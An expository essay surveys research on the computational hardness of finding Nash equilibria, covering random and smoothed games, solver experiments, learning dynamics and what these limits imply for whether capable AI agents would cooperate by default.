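Suppose each player has *n* actions and a computer draws all the payoffs independently from the same continuous distribution. A cell of the table is a pure equilibrium if Row's payoff is the highest in its column and Column's payoff is the highest in its row. These two conditions are independent and each holds with probability 1/*n*, so the expected number of pure equilibria among the *n*² cells is exactly one. As *n* grows, the chance of at least one approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

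*Nash Equilibria in Random Games* (Bárány, Vempala and Vetta, 2007) proved that a large random game almost certainly has an equilibrium in which each player mixes just two actions. To see why, suppose Row mixes two actions. We can plot each of Column's actions as a point whose coordinates are its payoffs against Row's two actions. Column's best replies lie on the upper-right edge of this cloud, and two of them can be best replies to the same mixture only if they are neighbours on that edge.

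An equilibrium needs a pair of Row's actions and a pair of Column's actions that are each neighbours on the edge defined by the other pair. If payoffs are uniformly distributed, an edge has only on the order of log *n* neighbouring pairs. But there are so many pairs to try that the expected number of matches grows like (log *n*)². An algorithm that checks single actions and then pairs usually finishes in little more than *n*³ steps.

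The chance that this search fails shrinks slowly, roughly as 1/log *n* for normally distributed payoffs. After a failure, the algorithm may need exponential time, so its average running time could still be exponential. Whether any algorithm has a polynomial average running time on random games remained an open question for 20 years. In *Finding a Nash equilibrium of a random win-lose game*, Collevecchio, Lugosi and colleagues (2025) found such an algorithm for most games in which each payoff is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise.

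If each player has 100 actions and *p* = 0.1, for example, the chance that no cell gives both players 1 is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When there is no such cell, the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes at most about 10⁴¹ steps, ignoring constants, so these games add almost nothing to the average running time. For smaller *p*, Collevecchio and colleagues look for loops of actions that resemble matching pennies, in which each action wins against the one before it. A loop gives an equilibrium if no action outside it wins against two of the opponent's actions in it. A few narrow ranges of *p* remain unsolved.

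Equilibria of random games also tend to be good for both players. If payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and each player has 100 actions, a player's payoff in a pure equilibrium is the highest of 100 random draws, which averages 0.99. Both players can do well because an action's benefit to one is unrelated to its effect on the other. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the action that benefits one player always hurts the other. Random games are therefore weak evidence about whether agents would find cooperative equilibria in games where these conflicts matter.

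The analysis by Bárány and colleagues also requires every payoff to have the same average. They point out that if it worked for arbitrary averages, one could quickly find approximate equilibria in every two-player game by adding a little noise to the payoffs and solving the resulting game.

### Adding noise to a hard game

Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng developed smoothed analysis to explain why the simplex method works well despite its exponential worst case. They proved that a version of the method takes polynomial time on average after a little noise is added to any linear program. Many researchers hoped that noise would also make equilibria easier to find in games, since the games used in the hardness proofs depend on precisely arranged payoffs.

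Chen and colleagues showed that adding very small noise to the payoffs does not make equilibria easy to find. If noise changes each payoff by at most σ, any equilibrium of the noisy game is a 2σ-equilibrium of the original. A fast method for noisy games would therefore find approximate equilibria of the original games, a problem that is PPAD-hard when σ is one over a power of *n*. They still conjectured that noise of a fixed size would make the problem easy.

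Boodaghians, Brakensiek and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Complexity of 2-player Nash Equilibria*, proved that it does not, if PPAD problems are hard for randomised algorithms. For some constant size of noise, the problem remains PPAD-hard even for algorithms that succeed only rarely. Their proof hides a hard game inside a much larger one:

1. Replace each action with many identical copies. The noise differs from copy to copy, so players who spread their play over many copies receive almost exactly the original payoffs on average.
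2. Add a large random zero-sum game. Without it, the players might settle on a few cells where the noise happens to favour both of them. With it, a cell that is unusually good for one player is usually bad for the other, who would move away.

With high probability, every equilibrium spreads play over many actions. The noise and the zero-sum payoffs then average out, which leaves an approximate equilibrium of the hidden game.

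This construction is far too large to describe games that anyone would play. If the full game has *n* actions, the hidden game has *n*^0.01, so hiding a game with ten actions requires a full game with 10¹⁰⁰. A more careful proof might need far fewer. The theorem also concerns very precise equilibria, and agents that accept a fixed ε can still use the quasi-polynomial sampling search. The zero-sum part dominates the payoffs, so the players have fairly little to gain by cooperating unless one adds bonuses that depend only on the other player's action.

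Boodaghians and colleagues cite work showing that an algorithm can efficiently find an equilibrium of a game if small changes to the payoffs hardly move its equilibria.

### Experiments with solvers

In *Simple Search Methods For Finding A Nash Equilibrium*, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham (2005) tested how solvers perform on games from the research literature. Their method guesses each player's *support*, the set of actions the player uses with positive probability. It tries small supports first and prefers supports of equal size for both players. In a two-player game, a linear program then checks whether an equilibrium exists with those supports. The method skips any support containing an action that does worse than another action against everything the opponent might use.

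They compared this search with Lemke–Howson on games from GAMUT, a program that generates many standard types of game, including price competition, wars of attrition and games on networks. They generated 100 games of each type, with 300 actions per player, and stopped any run after 30 minutes. The search had the lower median time on every type they reported. It solved many more games than Lemke–Howson on several types, and fewer on only one, by six games.

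The gap was especially large for random games. Lemke–Howson timed out on some games with 100 actions per player and solved none with more than 600. The search solved every game tested, up to 1,000 actions per player.

The search did well mainly because many GAMUT games have pure equilibria. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that their success is due as much to the games that interest researchers as to the method. Even Lemke–Howson, which does not favour small supports, found equilibria that used, on average, at most about ten of each player's 300 actions.

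To find harder cases, they varied the correlation between the two players' payoffs from −1, where the game is zero-sum, to 1, where the players want the same thing. Both methods did well at 0.9. The search had sharply more difficulty as the correlation fell from 0 to −0.3, and Lemke–Howson began to struggle at correlations about 0.3 higher. At −0.9, neither method solved any games. Such games have fewer equilibria, and their equilibria tend to use about half of each player's actions, the size with the most possible supports to try.

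A linear program would solve these games if the correlation between the players' payoffs were exactly −1, and it can still help at −0.9. One can split the payoffs into a zero-sum part and a part that both players share, then solve the zero-sum part alone. The solution spreads play over many actions, so the shared part nearly averages out. For 300 actions and normally distributed payoffs, a rough calculation suggests that neither player could gain more than one or two per cent of the payoff range by deviating from this solution. Agents could therefore easily find an approximate equilibrium, even though an exact one is hard to find.

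Another approach, mixed-integer programming, uses yes-or-no variables to record which actions each player uses. On GAMUT games, it outperformed Lemke–Howson but not the support search. On games built to have only medium-sized supports, it was much faster than the support search but no better than Lemke–Howson. The ranking of solvers therefore depends heavily on which games are tested.

With more players, even small games can be difficult. A game with six players and five actions each has 15,625 possible outcomes and 93,750 payoffs. Porter and colleagues compared their search with two established methods on random six-player games with three to eight actions per player. Their search solved most of the games at the two largest sizes, while the established methods solved none. Newer solvers pass the equilibrium conditions to general-purpose optimisation software, and some are faster than the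 standard programs. But all these experiments used payoff tables, so they do not cover the succinct games in which many agents would interact.

### What game-playing programs show

Computer programs play some enormous games very well. Their clearest successes are in two-player zero-sum games, where the theory already predicts that no-regret learning will work, so they are little evidence that equilibria are easier to find than the theory implies. In 2015 researchers at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved two-player limit hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes. They computed the best possible reply to their program's strategy and found that it would win less than a thousandth of a big blind (a standard forced bet) per hand on average.

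Programs have since succeeded in games with more players, but without any guarantee of equilibrium. In 2019 Pluribus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, using a form of regret minimisation that is not guaranteed to approach a Nash equilibrium when there are more than two players. In 2022 Meta's Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate alliances and then move at the same time. It scored more than twice the human players' average. Its success depended on predicting what humans would do as well as on planning.

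Beating opponents is weak evidence of having found an equilibrium. A rock–paper–scissors player who always chooses paper will beat people who choose rock too often, but will lose every game to someone who notices. In 2023 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues found a similar weakness in KataGo, a superhuman Go program. They trained another program specifically to exploit KataGo, and it won more than 97% of their games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so an equilibrium strategy would not have had this weakness.

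A real test is to compute how much each player could gain by deviating, as the Alberta researchers did. In larger games, researchers can usually only train an opponent to look for weaknesses, and a better opponent might find some that the first one missed.

With three or more players, or two players whose interests partly agree, even a true equilibrium strategy may do badly, because the others may be following a different equilibrium.

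These successes also don't show that programs can find equilibria with high welfare. In poker, the players' winnings add up to zero, apart from any fee to the house, so every equilibrium has the same welfare. Diplomacy rewards temporary alliances, but players compete for shares of a limited board. Cicero's results are evidence that a program can find partners and coordinate with them against others, which is only part of finding an outcome that benefits everyone.

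### Learning that never settles

Simulations of simpler learners suggest that failure to reach equilibrium may be common in some types of games. In 2013 Tobias Galla and Doyne Farmer generated random two-player games with many actions. They simulated players who gradually shifted towards actions that had paid well, or would have paid well, in the past. Depending on the correlation between payoffs and how long the players remembered, the players did one of three things:

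- settled on the same strategies from any starting point;
- settled on one of a very large number of possible outcomes;
- kept changing their strategies chaotically.

Chaos was typical when payoffs were negatively correlated and players had long memories. When payoffs were positively correlated, players with long memories tended to reach a stable outcome, but which one they reached depended on where they began. Aligned interests therefore helped players reach a stable outcome, but not necessarily the best one.

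Marco Pangallo, Torsten Heinrich and Farmer explained much of this in 2019 with *best-reply cycles*. In matching pennies, if both players show heads, Column's best reply is to switch to tails. Row then switches to tails, Column to heads, and Row to heads, which returns them to where they started. In their random games, such cycles became more common as the number of actions grew and the players' interests became more opposed. The prevalence of cycles predicted how often six well-known learning rules failed to settle.

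These results concern particular learning rules, and an agent might use a better one. Jason Milionis, Christos Papadimitriou and colleagues proved in 2023 that for some games, no rule of a broad kind has long-run resting points that are exactly the game's equilibria. In rules of this kind, the players' current strategies determine their next ones, and small changes in the current strategies cause only small changes in the next. The rules may use every player's payoffs, so the result goes beyond the earlier limits on uncoupled learning.

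The proof uses a game whose equilibria form a closed loop. The set of all possible strategies is a solid shape with no hole, so no continuous process can shrink it onto the loop. Such games are unusual, since a small change to the payoffs would break up the loop. But for approximate equilibria with a small enough ε, the result also holds for games with similar payoffs, so a game drawn at random has some chance of being one of them.

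Capable agents could still reach equilibrium without contradicting the theorem, by computing one equilibrium and moving straight to it while ignoring the others. The theorem's definition of success excludes this approach. Computing that equilibrium may be hard, but that obstacle is computational rather than geometric. Agents can also use randomness, or settle for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which no-regret learners approach on average even while their strategies cycle.

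### Structures that make games easier

Some games are easy because the two players' payoffs are related in a simple way. A game has *rank one* if the two payoffs in row *i* and column *j* of its table always add up to *u*ᵢ*v*ⱼ, for some list of numbers *u* for the rows and *v* for the columns. Collevecchio and colleagues cite a polynomial-time algorithm for finding an equilibrium of such games.

A business partnership could have this form. Suppose two partners' revenue is the product of their efforts, they divide it by any rule that depends on those efforts, and each bears a private cost for its own effort. Adding each partner's cost to the other's payoff leaves the equilibria unchanged and cancels the costs from the sum of the payoffs, so the result is a rank-one game. The partners can therefore find an equilibrium quickly, though it may not be the best one. When the sum of the payoffs is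 a combination of three or more such products, finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general.

Games of common interest are also fairly easy if the players accept a small ε. Suppose all players receive the same payoff, between 0 and 1, and one player at a time switches strategy whenever that gains more than ε. Each switch raises everyone's payoff by more than ε, so there must be fewer than 1/ε switches. With ε = 0.01, even thousands of players reach an approximate equilibrium in fewer than 100 switches, as long as they can compute their expected payoffs.

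The same reasoning applies to *potential games*, in which a single quantity rises whenever any player improves its own payoff. The radio stations play such a game, where the quantity is the number of links between stations on different channels. But players who switch one at a time can get stuck at a poor outcome, because escaping it might require several of them to switch together.

Very precise equilibria can be hard to find even when all players want the same thing. If many players share a payoff given by a short formula, finding such an equilibrium is complete for the class CLS, which contains the problems in both PPAD and PLS. PLS problems can be solved by making improvements until none remain, but the improvements may be tiny and exponentially many. CLS problems are no harder than those in PPAD and may be easier.

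Common interest within groups helps less when the groups compete. In a *team zero-sum game*, every member of a team receives the same payoff, and one team's gain is the other's loss. With one player on each team, this is the ordinary zero-sum game, which can be solved by linear programming. Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2026) report in *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* that finding a very precise equilibrium is CLS-complete with two or more players against one. They prove that with two against two it is PPAD-complete, even when the allowed error ε shrinks only polynomially as the game grows. Nobody knows whether the problem remains hard for a fixed ε and a fixed number of players.

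The difficulty arises because teammates must randomise independently. In the card game bridge, for example, partners are not allowed to secretly agree on what to do in each hand. If teammates could share secret random numbers, like the punishers in a repeated game, two teams of two with ten actions per member would play an ordinary zero-sum game with 100 joint actions on each side. The hardness result may also explain other researchers' finding that some natural learning methods fail to converge in games of two against two.

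Sparse interaction makes equilibria easier to find when the network is close to a tree, but limiting the number of neighbours is not enough. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding equilibria in team zero-sum games remains PPAD-complete even when every interaction involves only two players and each player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from those interactions.

Sparse networks also lack some of the advantages of random two-player games. Daskalakis, Dimakis and Mossel found that if each player has a limited number of neighbours and payoffs are random, the chance that a pure equilibrium exists falls exponentially with the number of players. In the simplest case, 100 players with two actions each are split into 50 separate pairs. Each pair's game has no pure equilibrium with probability 1/8. The whole network has one only if every pair does, and the chance of that is (7/8)⁵⁰, or about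 one in 800. Each pair can still find a mixed equilibrium by hand, because the pairs do not interact. In networks with many overlapping loops, the players cannot divide the problem up in this way.

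## Do the limits bind superhuman agents?

If the assumptions behind the hardness results hold, even a superhuman agent cannot find a Nash equilibrium in every large game, let alone a good one. But agents can often cooperate without finding an equilibrium, for example by signing a contract, simplifying the game or settling for a rough solution. Most of these methods require something else, such as a way to enforce deals or a rule that everyone accepts. People who expect capable agents to cooperate by default often assume these are already in place.

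### How much more computing power would help

Aaronson's *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) defends the principle that no physical device can solve NP-complete problems, the hardest problems in NP, in polynomial time. This claim is stronger than P ≠ NP because it also covers quantum computers and any other device physics allows. If true, it applies to every AI system, since each must run on a physical device.

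Aaronson describes the sort of computer that would break the principle by sending its output back in time to become its own input. Its program takes a number and returns it unchanged if it solves the problem. Otherwise, the program returns the next number, going back to zero after the last one. If only 5 solves the problem, an input of 3 would produce 4, which is impossible because the input and output have to be the same number. The only consistent history has 5 as both, so the computer finds the answer after a single check. In effect, it has found a fixed point of the program. A Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, but no known physical process finds fixed points with so little computation.

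Without such a device, agents can try to make up for hardness with speed. How much this helps depends on how fast the running time grows:

| Steps needed for size *n* | Largest size now | 1,000 times faster | A million times faster | A trillion times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *n*³ | 1,024 | 10,240 | 102,400 | about 10 million |
| *n* to the power log₂ *n* | 1,024 | about 1,435 | about 1,980 | about 3,630 |
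| 2ⁿ | 50 | about 60 | about 70 | about 90 |

In the quasi-polynomial row, the starting size is 1,024, or 2¹⁰, so the agent can already take (2¹⁰)¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps. A million is about 2²⁰, so a machine a million times faster can take about 2¹²⁰ steps, which raises the size to 2 to the power √120, or about 1,980. The starting point is generous, since 2¹⁰⁰ steps is far beyond any computer today.

If a problem takes 2ⁿ steps, even an enormous amount of hardware can solve it only for small *n*. A billion machines that each took 10¹⁸ steps a second for a billion years would take about 3 × 10⁴³ steps, enough for *n* = 144. A better algorithm could help more than a faster machine, but even the 3-SAT algorithms that OpenAI and Anthropic claim their models found are far from polynomial.

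The games may also get larger as agents become more capable. If each agent's plans cover 40 yes-or-no decisions instead of 20, the number of possible plans per agent rises from about a million to about a trillion. A rival that checks them one by one then needs about a million times as much computing power to finish in the same time. Roughgarden observes that people have always responded to faster computers by trying to solve larger problems, and AI agents would probably do the same.

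Not every game grows like this. Chess programs have improved greatly while the board has stayed at 64 squares. An agent that wants others to cooperate with it can also keep its own plans simple. Growth matters more when complicated plans work much better than simple ones, as they may in a global supply chain, or when agents benefit from being hard to predict.

### Why hardness may not matter

In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that such limits hardly matter. The essay replies to the technology writer Ramez Naam, who argued that improving intelligence probably gets harder as intelligence rises. If the difficulty of designing a mind grew with the square of its intelligence, a system twice as intelligent as its designers could design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent as those designers, or about 70% as intelligent as the system itself.

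Gwern replies that hardness results usually concern methods that give an exact answer in every case, which agents rarely need. Finding the shortest tour through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet programs have exactly solved examples with up to 85,900 cities. For a tour of 1.9 million places around the world, they have come within 0.05% of the shortest possible length. An agent can also change the problem. Warehouse robots may navigate less well than people, so their owners put barcodes on the floor to guide them.

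Small advantages can also have large effects. Gwern calculates that the best chess program of 2016 would have won about 94% of its games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and about 99.8% of five-game matches. He also quotes a similar point from Aaronson, that robots would need only better rules of thumb than people have to defeat humanity, not the ability to solve NP problems quickly.

Readers debated the essay on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion also titled *Complexity no bar to AI*. The original poster claimed that a problem's complexity class is almost no evidence of how hard the problem is in practice, but withdrew the strong version of this claim after a commenter objected that the class is a decent guide, especially if one looks at the average difficulty of finding an approximate answer. Another commenter doubted that randomness helps much in getting around hardness, because theorists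 suspect that any problem with a fast randomised algorithm also has a fast non-random one.

The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* takes a position like the one the poster withdrew. It claims that complexity theory has no practical implications for the limits of AI, because its results mainly describe how deterministic, fully general methods behave as problems grow. That describes the research on equilibria poorly, since it also covers randomised algorithms, approximate answers and games with noisy payoffs. But those results still concern general methods and large games.

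Gwern's examples of capability apply only partly to cooperation. A delivery company whose route is 0.05% too long wastes only that much mileage, but if an agreement between two agents is 0.05% short of an equilibrium, one of them can gain by breaking it. The small advantages that win chess matches could also help an agent find profitable ways to cheat that its partners had overlooked.

### What the alternatives require

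Agents that settle for an approximate equilibrium need a reason not to pursue the remaining gains. The trouble of changing plans may be reason enough for people, but very capable agents may be able to change plans with almost no effort. Someone would then have to impose a penalty for deviating that is at least as large as the gain.

Agents also have to find the approximate equilibrium. Roughgarden describes results on traffic games in which drivers choose fixed routes. If all the drivers have the same routes available, and delays do not rise too sharply with traffic, drivers who switch only to save at least 1% of their travel time soon stop switching. If different drivers have different routes available, finding an arrangement where nobody can save a given percentage is PLS-hard, and the drivers may keep switching for an exponentially long time.

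Redesigning the game can work very well. New doctors and hospitals could bargain in thousands of separate negotiations, but in some countries they send rankings to a clearing house, which quickly computes a stable match. The match needs little enforcement because no doctor and hospital would both prefer each other to the matches they were given. But someone had to set up the clearing house and persuade hospitals to use it. The choice of procedure also affects who benefits, so agents that can easily compute a match may still argue about which procedure to use. In the standard method, if the doctors make the proposals, each doctor gets the best hospital they could have in any stable match, while each hospital gets the worst result it could have in any stable match.

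Programs might be able to enforce some agreements without the courts that human contracts rely on. Clifton describes an idea that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004, in which two players in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate. A player who switched to a different program would face defection, so neither can gain by switching, and cooperation is an equilibrium.

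This takes almost no computation, since it only requires comparing two files. But both players must choose exactly the same program. If one of them adds a blank line, both programs defect. The players must also be sure that the code they read is the code that will choose the other's move. Clifton gives the example of two robots that make their moves by pressing buttons. Even if each can read the other's program, it may not be able to verify that the program controls which button the other robot presses.

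Agents who can sign a contract must still choose which plan to adopt, and in a succinct game the best plan may be too hard to find.

Tit-for-tat and similar strategies can enforce cooperation without a court, as long as the same agents keep meeting, care enough about the future and can see what the others did. The agents also need to agree on what counts as cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one of the two actions is already labelled "cooperate", but two firms that run a supply chain together might face 50 yes-or-no decisions, with about 10¹⁵ combinations. Reciprocity can enforce an agreement on one of these combinations, but it does not help the firms choose which one. Until they agree, neither can tell whether the other is cooperating.

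Capable agents may turn out to be good at building trust, enforcing deals and agreeing on rules, but this needs evidence beyond their ability to compute good strategies.

### Settling for less than a best response

Agents may not need to respond optimally to one another. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the word *satisficing* for choosing an option that is good enough, and one might expect good-enough arrangements to be easier to find than equilibria.

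Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, tested this with about the weakest standard possible. They asked only that no player choose its worst response, meaning an action strictly worse than every other available action. In rock–paper–scissors, for example, every tie meets this standard. If both players choose rock, each could have won with paper but would have lost with scissors. The game has no equilibrium without randomisation, so the weaker standard allows more outcomes.

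In general, however, the weaker standard does not make the search easier. Ahunbay and colleagues prove that in succinct games where players do not randomise, deciding whether any combination of actions meets this standard is NP-complete, as is deciding whether an equilibrium exists. This holds for any fixed number of actions per player, from two upwards. Even when all players want the same thing, which guarantees that such a combination exists, finding one is PLS-complete.

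The problem becomes easy if some agents may play their worst response. Suppose that 1,000 agents have ten actions each and all choose at random. Whatever the others do, each agent has at least a 90% chance of avoiding its worst response, so on average at least 90% of them avoid it. Ahunbay and colleagues show that a randomised algorithm can always find a combination of actions in which 90% do so, but that guaranteeing any higher fixed percentage is NP-hard. Similarly, it is easy to find a combination in which 10% of the agents play their best response, but NP-hard to guarantee more. They also identify a class of network games with many actions in which a fast randomised algorithm can find a combination where every agent avoids its worst response.

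These results depend on ranking actions without regard to how much better one is than another, so an agent may fail the standard even if its worst action yields only a billionth less than its best. Accepting a lower-ranked action usually does not make the problem much easier, but ignoring small gains can. For example, agents that all want the same thing can then quickly reach an approximate equilibrium.

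Randomising also makes the standard trivial to meet. An agent that chooses evenly among all its actions earns their average payoff, which is at least as high as the payoff of the worst action. The standard therefore guarantees little, since a group of agents that all acted at random would meet it but rarely achieve much.

In a game with two actions, avoiding the worst response means choosing the best one, which in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect. Satisficing could produce cooperation there only if the agents were satisfied with a particular payoff. Suppose that mutual cooperation pays 3 each and a lone defector gets 5. Two agents that are content with 3 will cooperate, because neither looks for more. But an agent that wants more can earn 5 by defecting against one of them. If people copy or fund the agents that earn the most, the contented ones may disappear. Developers could build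 agents with modest aims and protect them from exploitation, but that would be the kind of special effort that is unnecessary according to the default-cooperation argument.

### A failed premise and an open conclusion

One argument for cooperation is that capable agents are perfectly rational, perfectly rational agents play a good equilibrium, and so capable agents will cooperate. If finding equilibria is intractable, no agent that could exist is perfectly rational in this sense, so the argument fails. Agents might still cooperate for some other reason.

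Aaronson makes the corresponding criticism of classical economics, that even agents who knew everything about the state of the world would often find it intractable to act as the theory assumes. He adds that most games have several equilibria and that no general principle predicts which one will occur, although which one does might make the difference between war and peace. In his view, if the theorem that equilibria exist is relevant to debates about free markets, so is the theorem that they are hard to find. By the same reasoning, hardness theorems are relevant to the default-cooperation argument when its supporters rely on theorems that good equilibria exist.

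Roughgarden suggests that a more tractable concept, such as correlated equilibrium, will often give better predictions than Nash equilibrium, though he does not think computational hardness is a reason for theorists to abandon Nash equilibrium. For AI agents, this means asking which outcomes they could reach with the signals, contracts and time available to them.

One objection is that people and markets cooperate all the time without solving hard games. Hamilton and colleagues describe how societies have changed as they have grown. Groups of a few dozen hunter-gatherers managed with little hierarchy, farming communities of hundreds often had two levels of authority, and modern states divide their work among many agencies. Writing let people reuse old solutions. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that societies reorganise in these ways to keep coordination manageable as it gets harder. They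 offer this as a direction for research and have not tested it.

This history is good evidence that cooperation does not require anyone to solve the whole game. It is weaker evidence that cooperation arises by default, because people built those institutions over thousands of years and through much conflict.

It also shows little about how much people have missed, because nobody can count the better deals they never thought of. Aaronson asks how mathematicians have made so much progress if finding proofs is intractable in general, and suggests that they may favour problems whose special structure makes them easier. People may likewise make the deals that are easy to find.

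Aaronson accepts that complexity theory is imperfect, but argues that anyone who rejects its conclusions should say where it goes wrong. Someone who expects superhuman agents to reach good outcomes anyway could claim that PPAD problems are easy, that the games that matter have a helpful structure, that rough solutions are good enough, or that agents will bind themselves by contract. Mathematicians could settle the claim about PPAD, while the claim about structure needs evidence from real games, where solvers have had mixed results. Whether contracts will be available depends largely on what people build.

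### Where computation enters the argument

The default-cooperation argument needs a better outcome to exist, and needs agents to find it, settle on it and keep to it. Hardness affects these steps differently:

| Step | Relevant hardness result | Conditions | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Existence** | Deciding whether any joint plan reaches a given welfare can be NP-hard | Succinct game | Look for a plan that beats the status quo, even if it isn't the best |
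| **Finding** | Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and finding the best one is NP-hard | One-off game; agents choose independently; high precision | Use a contract, a trusted source of signals or, with two players, repeated play |
| **Selection** | Deciding whether a game has more than one Nash equilibrium is NP-hard | One-off table game; exact equilibria | Agree in advance on a rule or program that picks the outcome |
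| **Sustaining** | Computing the harshest punishment is NP-hard | Three or more players; punishers cannot coordinate in secret | Use a milder threat, or coordinate punishments with encryption |

These are all worst-case results, and they rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP or, for finding any Nash equilibrium, if PPAD problems are hard.

The limits on sustaining cooperation are the easiest to avoid. The limits on finding an equilibrium are harder to avoid when agents interact only once, have no contracts and care about small gains. Even with contracts, agents have to search for a good joint plan. More capable agents will usually find better plans than people would, but in a succinct game their plan may still be much worse than the best one without their being able to tell.

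Equilibrium selection is different because computation is seldom the main obstacle. Both drivers in Chicken can quickly list all three equilibria, and they still disagree about who should yield.

### Failures that faster computers would not prevent

Many failures of cooperation would remain even if every agent could instantly solve any game. In a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the solution is for both players to defect, because they cannot commit to anything else.

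Conflicting interests can also prevent a deal even when both sides want to be fair. In the example of two firms whose joint options pay them either 10 and 2 or 2 and 6, the egalitarian point gives each firm about 4.67 a year. The *Nash bargaining solution*, another standard rule for fair splits, maximises the product of their gains over the 2 a year that each can guarantee itself. Under this rule they use each option half the time, so the first firm gets 6 and the second gets 4. The first firm therefore prefers the Nash solution and the second prefers the egalitarian point, but no arrangement can pay 6 to the first and 4.67 to the second. Clifton warns that agents which commit to fair splits in advance can still end up in conflict if they use different rules.

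Faster agents might also make commitment races worse, since agents that can commit within milliseconds may do so before anyone has proposed a compromise. Clifton notes that agents that can watch each other closely may catch a dangerous commitment before it is final, but that a commitment is also more useful as a threat when the other side can see it.

Private information can cause a war even when the calculations are simple. Clifton cites a model by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay in which each side knows its own strength but not the other's. A settlement that always avoids war has to be acceptable to each side even when that side is as strong as it could be, which is possible only if war is destructive enough.

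For example, suppose two countries dispute land worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. Each country is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only its own government knows which. Evenly matched countries each win half the time, and a strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time. A strong country therefore expects to win 70% of the time, so it expects to gain 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting.

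A settlement cannot give more to countries that say they are strong, because weak ones would say so too. To be sure of avoiding war, it would have to give each country at least 60, or 120 in total, but there is only 100 to divide. Such a settlement would be possible only if war cost each side at least 20. If both countries knew each other's strength, they could always find a division that both preferred to war. For instance, two strong countries would each expect only 40 from fighting, so they could agree to split the land equally.

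Better computers could help indirectly if they made it easier for the countries to prove their strength or predict who would win. But both countries would have to trust the prediction. Clifton points out that if they disagree about the odds, they may have to bargain over whose estimate to use, which could lead to the same kind of dispute. They could defer to a third party, but only one that both consider impartial.

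Superhuman agents might also settle the question by sharing their reasons. The economist Robert Aumann proved that ideally rational agents who start with the same beliefs cannot knowingly keep disagreeing about a question of fact. Aaronson showed that this holds even when they can exchange only limited information. But two AI systems with different designers and training may not start with the same beliefs, and each would gain by exaggerating its own strength.
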